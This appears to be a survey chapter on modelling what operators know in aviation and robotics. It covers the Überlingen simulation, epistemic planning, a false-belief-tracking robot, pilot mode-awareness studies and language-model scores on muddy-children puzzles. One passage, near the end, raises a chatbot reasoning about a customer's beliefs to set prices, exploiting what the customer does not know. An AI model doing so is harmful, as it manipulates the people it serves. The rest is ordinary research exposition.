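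The controller was working alone because his colleague was on a break. Maintenance had degraded his radar and disconnected the telephones, and a late arrival at another airport kept him busy at a second workstation.

Clancey, Linde and colleagues rebuilt this situation at NASA in a simulator called Brahms (*Work Practice Simulation of Complex Human-Automation Systems in Safety Critical Situations*, 2013). The simulator keeps facts about the world separate from each agent's beliefs, and agents act on their beliefs. A simulated controller has to be at the radar display and read it to find out where an aircraft is. Activities such as radio calls take varying amounts of time, so two runs from the same starting conditions can end differently.

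They changed the conditions one or more at a time. These variants differ from the accident in at most one respect:

| Change | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A second controller is on duty | No collision, because the order to descend comes early enough |
| The Tupolev's crew follows TCAS | No collision |
| TCAS is switched off | Collision, because the controller's order comes too late |
| None | Depends on when the controller gives the order |

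The last row is the most informative. TCAS first warns a crew about nearby traffic and then, about 13 seconds later in this situation, tells them to climb or descend. If the controller orders the Tupolev to descend well before the traffic warning, it is already descending when TCAS chooses its instructions, so TCAS tells the Boeing to climb. If he gives the order well after the instructions, the Boeing has already descended far enough to pass below. The order is most dangerous in the seconds between the warning and the instructions. The Tupolev's crew then has an order to descend, but the aircraft's path has hardly changed, and TCAS receives no other information about the order. The controller also has no TCAS instruction to take into account when he gives it.

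An earlier order is therefore not always safer than a later one. Clancey and colleagues write that they had not seen a Brahms model so sensitive to timing in two decades. They conclude that when people and automated systems act without knowing about each other's actions, the situation can change too quickly for anyone to control.

An early version of the model produced 19 collisions in 100 runs of the accident scenario, but this is not an estimate of the real risk. The researchers examined ten of the runs in detail and found several errors. The simulated controller noticed the conflict about two minutes too early, and his calls lasted 2 to 4 seconds instead of 20 to 30. TCAS gave its traffic warning about 15 seconds too soon. In the real accident, the controller spoke between the warning and the instructions, but he did not do so in any of the ten runs.

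The researchers corrected these errors and narrowed the variation in the flight paths so that the Tupolev always arrived above the Boeing. In one of ten later runs, the controller's order came just before the TCAS instructions, and the aircraft passed within 50 feet of each other vertically, which counts as a collision. In another, his order came after the instructions, and the aircraft passed more than 600 feet apart. The corrected model reproduces the accident and some close variants of it. Because the researchers adjusted it to match this accident, it gives less support for predictions about other accidents.

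The case missing from the first ten runs also shows a general weakness of simulation. If a dangerous sequence has a 1% chance of occurring in each run, 100 runs will miss it about 37% of the time. A model checker would find the sequence if the model contained it, but model checkers can handle only much simpler models. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines the two methods to look for automation surprises early in the design process. In Wang and Pinto's combination, analysts simulate one air traffic scenario, use a model checker to search all the scenarios close to it, and then examine any failures in more detail in the simulator.

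### Beliefs about a moving aircraft

Altitude and speed change continuously, so a checker that visits states one by one has to divide them into a few ranges, as Ahrenbach did with airspeed. Martins, Platzer and Leite (2019), in *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems*, use proofs instead. They add operators for belief and for learning from observations to a logic that describes physical motion with differential equations. An action can then depend on what a controller believes about the altitude, while the safety property concerns the real altitude. They illustrate the logic by proving that a simplified aircraft controller of this kind is safe.

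A controller can act unsafely if it treats a sensor reading as the true value, as an invented example shows. An aircraft must not go below 1,000 feet. Every five seconds, its controller decides whether to descend at 20 feet per second until the next decision, a drop of 100 feet. The altimeter may be wrong by up to 50 feet. If the controller treats a reading of 1,100 feet as the true altitude, it will descend, but the aircraft may be at 1,050 feet and end up at 950. The controller should descend only if it believes that the altitude is at least 1,100 feet, meaning that every altitude compatible with the reading is at least 1,100 feet. The reading must therefore be at least 1,150 feet.

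For a reading a, a maximum error e, a descent rate v, an interval t and a minimum altitude m, the condition is

a − e − vt ≥ m.

The true altitude is at least a − e, so it is still at least m after t seconds. This argument covers infinitely many altitudes, which no list of states could do. It fails if the error can exceed e, as it would with a frozen altimeter. The controller's belief may then be false, and a proof that assumes accurate error limits does not rule this out.

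### How large the model can be, and who supplies the human

The number of states grows very quickly as a model becomes more detailed, a problem called state explosion. Each additional true-or-false variable can double the number. In Bolton's tests, each further miscommunication he allowed multiplied it by roughly five to eight. His checks took only seconds because he reduced the 360 possible headings to four values, one right and three wrong. Five remembered headings then have 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations, instead of about six trillion with all 360 headings.

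Modelling knowledge can make the problem worse, because including an operator's memory in her local state separates states that would otherwise count as one. Leaving her memory out reduces the number of states, but the model may then miss things she knows.

Modellers must also decide what the model of the human should contain, which more computing power would not settle. According to Rushby, mental models can come from human-factors experts or from training materials. A model based on training materials describes what pilots should believe, which may differ from what a particular pilot believes. Bolton's protocols likewise describe what the crew is supposed to do, with errors added. Clancey and colleagues used the accident report and a transcript, which gave them better evidence about one controller on one night. Wang and Pinto still regard extracting an accurate mental model from an operator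 as an open problem.

Crow and colleagues proposed a way to make the problem more manageable. Researchers would first build a mental model from questionnaires, then check and refine it until they reach the smallest one that is still safe. That model lists what an operator must understand about the machine, which instructors can teach and test. If the smallest safe model is too large for people to remember, designers need to simplify the machine.

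## Robots that plan with a model of what people know

Like a model checker, a planner searches through possible sequences of events, but it looks for actions that achieve a goal instead of a history that ends in failure. An ordinary planning problem consists of a starting state, a list of available actions and a goal, such as "the parcel is at home". In 2011, Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen used DEL to express such problems. In their approach, called epistemic planning, the states are Kripke models, the actions are event models, and product update computes the state after each action. The goal is a formula, so it can require that somebody knows or does not know something.

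*A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) describes a father who wants to collect his daughter's birthday present and wrap it without her finding out that he has it. If she is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office. A planner that did not model what she can see would have no basis for preferring that plan.

The present is at one of two post offices, and the father does not know which. He can phone one of them and ask. While planning, he cannot predict the answer, but he can predict that he will know where to go once he hears it. The Kripke model for after the call contains both possible outcomes, with no link between them, because by then he will be able to tell them apart.

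### Whether to say that a tool has moved

Suppose a workshop robot has moved a wrench from a drawer to a cabinet while a colleague was out of the room. She knows that the robot sometimes tidies up, so she cannot tell whether the wrench is still in the drawer. The model has two worlds, *drawer* and *cabinet*, and *cabinet* is the actual one. Only the robot can tell them apart. The goal is for her to have the wrench in her hand. Two actions are available. The robot can tell her that the wrench is in the cabinet, and she can try the cabinet, meaning she opens it and takes the wrench if it is there.

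The shortest candidate plan is for her to try the cabinet. The robot knows this would work, but she has to carry it out, and as far as she knows, the wrench may not be there. A robot that waits for her to go straight to the cabinet is wrongly assuming that she knows what it knows.

In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (2017), Engesser, Bolander and colleagues prevent this mistake with perspective shifts. The planner keeps a set of worlds that may be actual, which for the robot contains only *cabinet*. When the next action belongs to the colleague, the planner adds every world that she cannot distinguish from those in the set, in this case *drawer*. A plan can include her action only if it leads to success from every world in the enlarged set. Trying the cabinet fails from *drawer*, so the planner rejects the one-step plan.

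If the robot tells her first, the announcement deletes *drawer*. Shifting to her perspective now adds nothing, and trying the cabinet is certain to work. With ((a))φ short for "action a is possible, and φ is true afterwards", the two-step plan satisfies

K_robot ((tell)) K_colleague ((try the cabinet)) goal.

The robot knows that it can tell her, and that she will then know that trying the cabinet gets her the wrench. It does not have to give her instructions, because she can work out the second step herself. Longer plans follow the same pattern, with a K for the agent who performs each action. In the original example, Anne leaves a key under the doormat for Bob, and her plan counts as complete only if she also calls to tell him where it is.

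If the colleague saw the robot move the wrench, the model contains only *cabinet*, the one-step plan passes the test, and the robot can keep quiet. A less clear case arises if she can also try the drawer. She is then certain to find the wrench by trying the drawer and then the cabinet. This takes two actions, the same number as a remark from the robot followed by one trip to the cabinet, so a planner that only counts actions ranks the two plans equally. To make the robot speak up, the modeller has to weight the actions, as in the alert game, so that a short remark adds less to a plan's total than a wasted trip.

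### Coordination without an agreement

Engesser and colleagues call this kind of coordination implicit because the agents share a goal but never agree on a plan. Each plans alone, and they coordinate by observing each other's actions and announcements.

In one of their examples, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only reach agent 2. The other two know the letter is for one of them, but not which one. Agent 1 hands it to agent 2, who reads the name on the envelope and passes it on. Agent 1 can foresee this from the start, but agent 2 cannot confirm that passing the letter on will be right until it reads the name, since it may be the addressee. It can still prepare a policy, a plan that depends on what it finds out. Under this policy, it will keep the letter if its own name is on the envelope and otherwise pass it on.

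Their planner solved such problems with 50 agents in about five seconds on average. It took about 39 seconds with 30 agents in a harder version, where agents who receive the letter can check only whether it is for them. The time grew exponentially with the length of the plan. The planner took about two hours on a card problem in which Alice and Bob each hold three of seven cards and Eve holds the last. Alice and Bob have to tell each other their hands in public without revealing to Eve who holds any single card. The planner had to choose Alice's announcement from 46,376 candidates, even though Engesser and colleagues had fixed the form of both announcements in advance.

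Planning from the other's perspective does not settle who should act. Suppose the robot and its colleague both know that the wrench is in the cabinet, and they want it on the workbench. Either of them can fetch it, so "the robot fetches it" and "the colleague fetches it" are both implicitly coordinated plans. If each adopts the plan in which the other fetches it, both wait. Neither learns anything from waiting, so they can make the same choice when they plan again. Ann and Bill's announcement game had the same problem, because it had two equilibria and the theory gave no way to choose between them.

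A rule that anyone who can act should do so would end the waiting, but it can cause a different failure. Suppose the robot and its colleague want to get a trolley out of a corridor. The robot knows that the north door is unlocked, the colleague knows that the south door is, and neither knows about the other door. The robot pushes the trolley north and the colleague pushes it back. Each has a plan that would work if the other left the trolley alone. The event model for a push only changes the trolley's position, so neither can infer from a push that the other knows another way out. People would presumably ask after the second push, but a planner that prefers short plans would not, because an announcement about the door adds a step. Engesser and colleagues mention such endless loops, which they call livelocks, but leave open when they arise and how agents can avoid them.

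Agreeing in advance that the robot always does the fetching would solve the wrench problem, but the method was meant to make such agreements unnecessary.

### A robot that tracks false beliefs

The colleague in these plans may be unsure where the wrench is, but she cannot have a false belief about it, because the planner's models represent only knowledge. In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander (2020) built a robot that keeps track of people's false beliefs. They tested it with a task from developmental psychology. A child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and leave the room, and then watches Anne move the marble to a box. The child then has to say where Sally believes the marble is.

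Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces its systematic use in robots to a 2002 paper by Scassellati. Earlier robots that passed the Sally-Anne task kept a separate store of beliefs for each person. Such a store can record where Sally believes the marble is, but not where Anne thinks Sally believes it is. DEL can represent both beliefs. Bolander showed this in *Seeing is Believing* by formalising the Sally-Anne task and a second-order task about chocolate.

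Dissing and Bolander used a Pepper, a humanoid robot, with two depth cameras on tripods beside it. One camera covered a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes with lids, and the other covered the people behind the table. Software recognised faces and body positions, and identified the cubes and boxes by printed markers. When someone picked up a cube and it then disappeared into a box, the program recorded that this person had put it there.

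For each action, the program makes two copies of the current worlds. It changes the facts in one copy to represent the beliefs of everyone who saw the action. It leaves the facts in the other copy unchanged to represent the beliefs of everyone who didn't see it. If person B moves the red cube from box 1 to box 2 while person A is outside, A's belief link leads to the unchanged copy, where the cube is still in box 1. Each copy also contains links representing what people believe about one another, so the program can answer questions about nested beliefs of any depth.

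Fifty people who were unfamiliar with the robot played the roles of Sally and Anne in 25 experiments. The robot identified the false beliefs correctly every time, but in most experiments it missed at least one action and the experimenters had to ask the participant to repeat it. This usually happened because someone moved a cube too fast and its marker blurred. The logic guarantees the right answer if the program receives the right actions, so the experiments mainly tested the cameras. In a workshop, nobody would be there to notice a missed action and ask for it again.

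Dissing and Bolander also invented a second-order task. It begins with A, B and C in the room and the red cube in box 1:

1. A leaves.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C puts it back in box 1.
4. A returns, moves the cube to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2. But each believes that the other thinks it is in box 1, since neither saw the other move it. The researchers designed the task on paper and then acted it out in front of the robot, which answered correctly without any new programming. They do not say how often they repeated the task. As far as they know, no robot had passed a higher-order false-belief task before.

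Step 3 also avoids a weakness of the model. Because C puts the cube back, A finds it where she last saw it, and nobody discovers a mistake. Suppose C had left it in box 2, and A had taken it from there and put it in box 3. The program would delete "in box 2" from A's beliefs, although it was never among them, and add "in box 3". Her old belief "in box 1" would remain, so in the model she would believe that the cube was in both box 1 and box 3. Dissing and Bolander acknowledge that their models cannot represent people recovering from false beliefs, and suggest ranking the worlds by plausibility, which would also help the pilot logic.

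The program makes other simplifications that matter outside the laboratory. It assumes that everyone in the room sees everything that happens there, so it would count the operator from the cooling-pump example as having seen the warning light even when she had turned to another screen. It also assumes that the robot is never wrong. If the cameras miss a move, the robot may "correct" a person who is right. And because the program starts from a single world and each action leaves each person with exactly one belief link, everyone in the model always has a definite belief about where every cube is. The program therefore cannot represent someone like the colleague who was unsure about the wrench. Engesser and colleagues' planner has the opposite limitation, since it can model a person who is unsure but not one who is mistaken.

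The robot can also offer help. If someone says she has come for a particular cube, the robot checks whether she believes the cube is where it really is, and tells her the location only if she does not. It treats a hand reaching towards a box as a sign that she wants something she believes is inside. The robot follows fixed rules in these cases and does not plan. Dissing and Bolander suggest planning with implicit coordination as a more general way to decide what to announce to whom.

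### Partners who find things out or leave the room

Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021), in *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, put such a planner on a robot. In their example, a woman asks a service robot to help her find her glasses. If the robot simply plans to find the glasses and then announce where they are, it may still make the announcement after she has found them herself. The goal in their planner is that she knows where the glasses are, and the planner produces a policy instead of a fixed sequence of actions, so the robot can stop once she picks them up.

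The planner also represents what she learns by watching the robot. If the robot looks into one of two boxes in front of her, she cannot see what it sees, but she knows that it now knows where the glasses are.

A policy makes sense only if it prescribes the same action whenever the robot has the same information. Product update makes this difficult to check because it gives the worlds new names after every action, so two models that represent the same knowledge may look different. Bolander and colleagues devised an algorithm that reduces such models to the same standard form. They compared the planner with an older one on benchmark problems and demonstrated the robot in collaboration scenarios.

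*Human-Aware Epistemic Task Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) describes a planner for tasks in which a person leaves briefly while the robot keeps working. When she returns, she can see some of what the robot has done, but not all of it. For example, she can see parts it has put in a transparent box, but if the box is opaque, the robot has to tell her about them or delay that step until she is back.

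*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) deals with disagreements between an assistive robot and its user about the state of the world, for example about a green mug. Either side may be wrong, a possibility that Dissing and Bolander's model excludes.

### Problems that no planner can solve in general

With one agent and a fixed list of facts, there are only finitely many states of knowledge, so a planner that skips states it has already examined will either find a plan or run out of states. With a second agent, the search may never end, because the agents' knowledge about each other's knowledge can be nested to any depth.

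*Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2020) treats the coordinated attack as a planning problem in which each general can send messages. A plan with n messages reaches n layers of "everyone knows", but no plan reaches common knowledge, as Halpern and Moses proved. A simple search will never establish that no such plan exists, because every delivered message leads to a state that the search has not reached before. Epistemic planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can correctly determine for every problem whether a plan exists.

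It is undecidable even with two agents, no use of common knowledge and no actions that change physical facts. Bolander's 2017 introduction collects the restrictions that make it decidable, for plans that are fixed sequences of actions. Each row adds to the one above:

| Restriction | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists | What the robot can no longer plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an action is possible, and what it does, may depend on physical facts but not on what anyone knows | Decidable, but the known upper limit on the time is a tower of n + 1 exponentials for a goal with n layers of knowledge | Asking a question when the answer may be "I don't know" |
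| No action changes a physical fact | PSPACE-complete | Moving anything |
| Only certain kinds of action, such as public and private announcements | NP-complete: a proposed plan is easy to check, but finding one may take very long | Most other actions that people observe only in part |

The actions in the wrench example meet the first restriction, since they depend only on where the wrench is, but not the second, because the colleague takes the wrench out of the cabinet. The second restriction is hard to accept for a service robot, since most of its work is moving things.

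Another option is to limit how deeply knowledge can be nested. This leaves finitely many states, and a program can translate the task into an ordinary planning problem. A limit of one layer rules out the task with A, B and C. According to Bolander and colleagues, another planner uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples continuations instead of examining them all. This saves time but may miss a plan that exists.

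A robot can still keep track of beliefs. Dissing and Bolander's program only updates its model and looks up answers, which it did 50 times a second in their scenarios.

### Newer planners and language models

Some researchers have recently tried to make planning with DEL faster or more widely useful. *DELPHIC* (2023) represents the agents' information with mathematical objects called possibilities instead of Kripke models. *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) applies implicit coordination to teams of robots. Thielscher and Son describe DEL as close to a standard for this kind of planning. They also explain that planners keep all agents' beliefs in a single Kripke model because the program can then predict the result of a plan by updating only that model, action by action.

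Thielscher and Son list, among emerging applications, combining epistemic planning with large language models to plan a conversation around what the user believes. They also imagine a chatbot that reasons about a customer's state of mind to decide what price to offer. The method that lets a robot avoid telling people what they already know could therefore also serve a seller who benefits from what the customer does not know, since epistemic planning expresses both aims as goal formulas.

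Event models are difficult to write by hand, and Dissing and Bolander's robot can process only questions that fit a fixed grammar. A language model could translate ordinary speech into queries and event models, leaving the planner to calculate beliefs. The planner would then depend on the translation, as the Pepper depended on its cameras. If the language model mistranslated "I've put it back" and recorded the wrong place, the robot would be wrong about both where the wrench is and what the colleague knows about it.

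### Demonstrations and measured gains

Dissing and Bolander measured whether their robot identified people's beliefs correctly, and Engesser and colleagues measured how long their planner took. Neither measurement shows whether people work faster or make fewer mistakes with such a robot. Researchers would have to compare it with one that does not track beliefs. A robot that always announces where the tool is would be a demanding comparison, because the belief-tracking robot would have to perform well enough to justify being much harder to build.

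Invented numbers show why. Suppose a colleague comes for the wrench and does not know where it is on 10% of her visits. Searching costs her 60 seconds, and listening to the robot costs her one. If the robot never speaks, she loses six seconds per visit on average. If it always speaks, she loses one. A robot that tracks her beliefs perfectly speaks only when she needs it and costs her 0.1 seconds. But if it wrongly assumes that she knows the location in a share u of the cases in which she does not, her average loss is

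0.1 × (60u + 1 × (1 − u)) = 0.1 + 5.9u seconds.

For this to be better than always speaking, u must be below about 15%. A robot that assumes everyone in the room watched it move the wrench could easily have a higher error rate. If listening took up ten seconds of her time instead of one, for example because the remark interrupted difficult work, tracking her beliefs would be better at any error rate below 100%.

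## Experiments on how people and language models reason about knowledge

Dissing and Bolander's robot assumes that everyone in a room sees whatever happens there, and many models of operators rely on a similar assumption about displays. In these models, if a mode is on the screen, the pilot's local state includes it, and she knows what follows from it. Researchers can test this by giving pilots a simulated flight, putting the autopilot in an unexpected mode, and recording what the pilots look at and do.

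### Mode changes that pilots miss

On the airliners Boeing studied, the main flight display briefly draws a green box around a mode's name after the mode changes. Pilots still miss 30–40% of these changes, according to Boeing research cited by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008). At a miss rate of 35%, the alert in the invented cockpit game would still be worth sounding, but a computer programmed to treat every displayed change as known to the pilot would be wrong about a third of the time.

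Pilots may miss changes because they don't look at the display or because they look without understanding what it means, and the miss rate can't distinguish between the two. Mumaw ran an experiment with Nadine Sarter, Christopher Wickens and others to separate these explanations, which he describes in *What's it doing now?* (2000). Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines each flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, sometimes put false mode changes on the display, and afterwards tested the pilots' understanding of the autopilot.

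In *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, Mumaw and Billman describe one event in which the autopilot was in a mode called VNAV ALT during cruise. The aircraft does not begin its planned descent in this mode, so the pilot had to change to VNAV PTH to descend on schedule. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode in time. Nine looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and did nothing, and the other seven apparently did not look. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

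A more conspicuous display might have helped the seven, who did not notice the information. The nine had the information but may not have known the rule that VNAV ALT prevents the descent. In a possible-worlds model where every pilot knows how the autopilot works, all nine would know that the aircraft would stay level. Moses and Shamo's bounded knowledge can describe them better, because the modeller can leave the rule off a pilot's list.

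Some of the nine may not have taken in the words at all. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can look at a display while thinking about a holiday or listening to the radio. In an experiment they cite, almost half of the people following the action in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through it. Eye tracking can also miss things that pilots do notice, because they can see movement at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye tracking with what pilots say, what they do and how well they answer questions about the modes. They suggest that taking the right control action may be the best single sign of awareness.

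### Pilots who did not know what they did not know

An earlier experiment by researchers at Ohio State University shows that even the right action can be misleading. Twenty airline pilots, 14 with experience on the Boeing 737-300 and six about to finish their training for it, flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Just before takeoff, an experimenter asked how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the engines towards takeoff power, so a pilot must disconnect it before pulling the levers back. Otherwise, the levers will move forward again.

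Sixteen pilots left out the step of disconnecting the automatic throttle. When the experimenter asked whether they would disconnect it, only three realised that they had missed the step. Two were unsure and said they would hold the levers back just in case. Of the four who gave the right answer immediately, one thought that disconnecting was just standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise. In a real aborted takeoff, he would have acted the same way as a pilot who understood the system.

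The three pilots who remembered the step when prompted are also hard to explain with bounded knowledge. In Moses and Shamo's model, an operator applies every rule she has learned whenever its premises hold, but these pilots apparently knew the rule and did not apply it until someone mentioned the automatic throttle.

The researchers also made the aircraft lose the glideslope, a radio signal that guides it down to the runway, and the glideslope marks disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display during this part of the flight. The researchers did not measure the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing a mark is a poor way to indicate a failure. Like the careless operator with her empty inbox, these pilots may have taken the absence of a signal to mean that all was well.

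The debriefing gave some direct evidence that pilots lack negative introspection. One comment was "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots also had more problems, and more serious ones, than earlier surveys of pilots' opinions had suggested, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. But this comparison cannot show how often a particular pilot was sure of a wrong answer. To measure that, the researchers would have had to record each pilot's confidence before the test.

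Experience helped with some of these problems. Five of the six trainee pilots entered a new target, such as an altitude, at least once without activating a mode that would use it. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. The count of omissions does not show whether the trainees forgot the step or believed that entering the number was enough.

### Noticing a problem without finding its cause

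On the Airbus A320, pilots use the same knob to set either the angle or the rate of descent. On the original display, "−32" could mean a descent of 3.2 degrees or one of 3,200 feet per minute. At an approach speed of 140 knots, a 3.2-degree descent is only about 790 feet per minute. Investigators suspected that the crew of an A320 that hit high ground near Strasbourg in January 1992 had confused the two modes.

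In *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, Johnson and Pritchett (1995) recreated this mistake for 12 airline pilots in a simulator at MIT. They told the pilots that the study was about a head-up display, a glass screen that lets a pilot see flight data while looking outside. On each approach, the pilot called out the descent angle and an experimenter entered it. On the fourth approach, the experimenter secretly selected a descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.2 degrees.

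| Pilot's reaction | Number of pilots |
|---|---|
| Recognised the wrong mode at once and had it corrected | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 1,500 feet | 1 |
| Took manual control after losing about 2,800 feet, too late to avoid the ground | 6 |
| Took no action before the aircraft hit the ground | 4 |

A descent of 2,800 feet at 3,200 feet per minute takes a little over 50 seconds. The main flight display showed the active mode throughout, and the head-up display showed the descent rate. Johnson and Pritchett found no significant differences in pilots' reactions by age or flight hours.

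All 12 pilots were confused and worried by the steepening descent, including the four who did not act. Moses and Shamo's standard of adequacy requires an operator to recognise that the state of the system is unacceptable. These pilots seem to have come close to meeting it, yet ten of them would have crashed. The standard has no time limit, and a pilot who recognises a bad state may still need a minute to decide what to do.

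Some of the pilots asked for a shallower angle or for speed brakes, so they apparently still believed the autopilot was controlling the angle. A logically omniscient pilot would soon have given up that belief, because it did not fit the descent rate she saw. These pilots kept it while knowing that something was wrong. The four pilots who let the descent continue are also hard to model in the pilot logic. Under its rationality axiom, a pilot lets the autopilot carry on only if she believes this is safe, but these pilots were already worried. They may have half believed it was safe, or they may have been waiting for more evidence, and the logic cannot express either.

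The experiment probably made the error harder to notice than it would be in normal service. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used a head-up display, and the researchers deliberately drew their attention away from the autopilot. The pilots also had no reason to suspect the person who entered their instructions.

### How many layers people use

The pilots in these experiments had to know about an aircraft. Researchers use games to study how people reason when they also have to consider what others think. In 1995, the economist Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment with a guessing game in which each player chooses a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose at random expects an average of 50, so she chooses 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 chooses 22. Each further step lowers the number,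 and with unlimited steps it reaches 0. In the first round, most players chose numbers that corresponded to roughly one or two steps, and very few chose numbers close to 0.

The players may have been able to reason further than their choices suggest. A player who sees that perfect reasoners would all choose 0 should still choose about 22 if she thinks the others will choose 33. The game therefore measures both how deeply players can reason and what they expect of one another.

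Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested more directly how common knowledge affects cooperation in 2014. Their participants could work alone for a smaller, certain profit or try to work with a partner for a larger one, which they would receive only if the partner tried too. Some participants knew of the opportunity without knowing whether the partner did. Others also knew that the partner knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the opportunity to both partners. Participants tried to work together most often after the loudspeaker announcement, less often when they knew only that the partner knew, and least often when they didn't know whether the partner knew.

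These participants reasoned differently from the players in Rubinstein's electronic mail game, who would gain nothing from a few extra layers of knowledge. Thomas and his colleagues concluded that people treat common knowledge as a separate category. This would explain how people can use it without working through endless layers, and why a horn that everyone hears is a good signal for a task that several people must start together. An alert that only the pilot has to act on does not depend on how many layers she can follow.

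### Language models on familiar and altered puzzles

A computer that helps an operator might use a language model to work out what the operator knows. In 2023, Damien Sileo and Antoine Lernould used dynamic epistemic logic (DEL) to generate the questions in MindGames, a benchmark for language models, and found that the models of the time did poorly. Models have improved since then, but a high score on the muddy children puzzle could mean only that the solution appeared many times in the model's training data.

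Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, therefore added four new stories to three classic puzzle stories and varied who can see whom. In one new story, tenants wear green lanyards if their flats have passed a safety inspection and red ones if they have not. In the symmetric puzzles, everyone sees everyone else's status but not their own. In the asymmetric ones, each person sees a random selection of people. They made 100 puzzles for each combination of story and arrangement, or 1,400 in total.

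The language model plays one of ten people. It receives the public announcement, a description of what it can see and everyone's answers in the earlier rounds. It must then answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether it has the status in question. Gabay and colleagues ask only in the first round in which the available information determines the answer, so "I don't know" is always wrong.

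In the symmetric puzzles, a formula gives this round. If k people have the status and the announcement was that at least q do, those who have it find out in round

k − q + 1,

and the others find out one round later. With two muddy children and an announcement that at least one is muddy, this gives round 2, as in the original puzzle.

The formula fails when people can see only some of the others. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla are told that at least two of their flats have passed. Anna can see only Ben's lanyard, Ben only Carla's and Carla only Anna's. Anna's and Ben's flats have passed, and Carla's has not. In the first round, Ben sees from Carla's lanyard that her flat has failed, so he knows his has passed. Anna sees that Ben's flat has passed, but she can't yet tell whether hers has. Once Ben says he knows, she can infer that he saw that Carla's flat had failed. Since at least two flats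 passed, hers must be one of them. Under the formula, Anna would have known in round 1, but she needs round 2. The asymmetric puzzles in the benchmark all require a third round, in which the model has to consider what the others concluded from the first round of answers.

Four of the nine language models did well enough on the symmetric version of the muddy children puzzle for Gabay and colleagues to include them in the main comparison:

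| Model | Classic, symmetric | New, symmetric | Classic, asymmetric | New, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 235B, thinking version | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The F1 score for "yes" is high only if most of the model's "yes" answers are right and the model also answers "yes" in most of the cases where it should. The F1 score for "no" works the same way. In the asymmetric puzzles, 60% of the right answers are "yes", so a program that always said "yes" would score about 0.38, and one that tossed a coin would score about 0.49.

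New stories made little difference to the symmetric puzzles, so the models had not simply memorised the classic texts. But changing who sees whom brought most scores close to or below chance. GPT-5-nano did worse with the new stories than with the classic ones, while GPT-5 did better, perhaps because the classic stories led it to the usual solution, which no longer applied.

Gabay and colleagues conclude that the models mostly recognise known patterns and have limited ability to work out what agents know. The symmetric puzzles are even weaker evidence of reasoning than this conclusion suggests. Because their questions concern only one round, the right answer is always "no" if somebody has already worked out their own status and "yes" otherwise. This rule ignores the announcement and everything the model can see. A perfect score therefore does not require reasoning about possible worlds, although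 the models had no chance to learn the rule from the test. The rule fails for Anna, whose right answer is "yes" even though Ben has already worked out his status.

The low scores on the asymmetric puzzles are also hard to interpret. A score of 0.08 probably means that GPT-5-nano mostly answered "I don't know", since otherwise almost all its answers would have to be wrong. A model that answered "I don't know" to 80% of the puzzles and solved the rest correctly would score 0.33, about the same as GPT-5 on the classic stories. In a cockpit, a computer that reports it cannot tell what the pilot knows is much safer than one that guesses wrongly, but the F1 score does not distinguish between them.

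The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of many different points of view without a formula, rather than the depth of the reasoning. The models solved symmetric puzzles that run to ten rounds, while the asymmetric ones stop at three. A conventional program can do this tracking easily. With ten people of whom at least eight have the status, there are only 56 possible worlds to begin with, and Gabay and colleagues' solver finds the right answers by eliminating worlds after each round. They suggest testing language models with access to external memory to help them keep track.

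The other five models scored between 46% and 52% on the symmetric muddy children puzzle, no better than chance. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, is much more capable than the other four. The prompt told the models to give the answer first and explain it on a new line. The four successful models reason privately by default before they write anything. If Claude Opus 4.6 ran without private reasoning, it had to answer before it could work through the puzzle, and its score is weak evidence of how well it could do with private reasoning. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

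Even a perfect score on these puzzles would not show that a language model can track what a real operator knows. Gabay and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles contain no private messages, deception or revision of beliefs. The people in them also notice everything they can see and immediately draw every conclusion that follows. A program that made the same assumptions in the 747 experiment would have counted nine pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" as knowing that the aircraft would not descend. Researchers could test a model directly by giving it the recordings from such an experiment, asking what each pilot understood, and comparing its answers with the pilots' actions and their later answers to questions about the modes.
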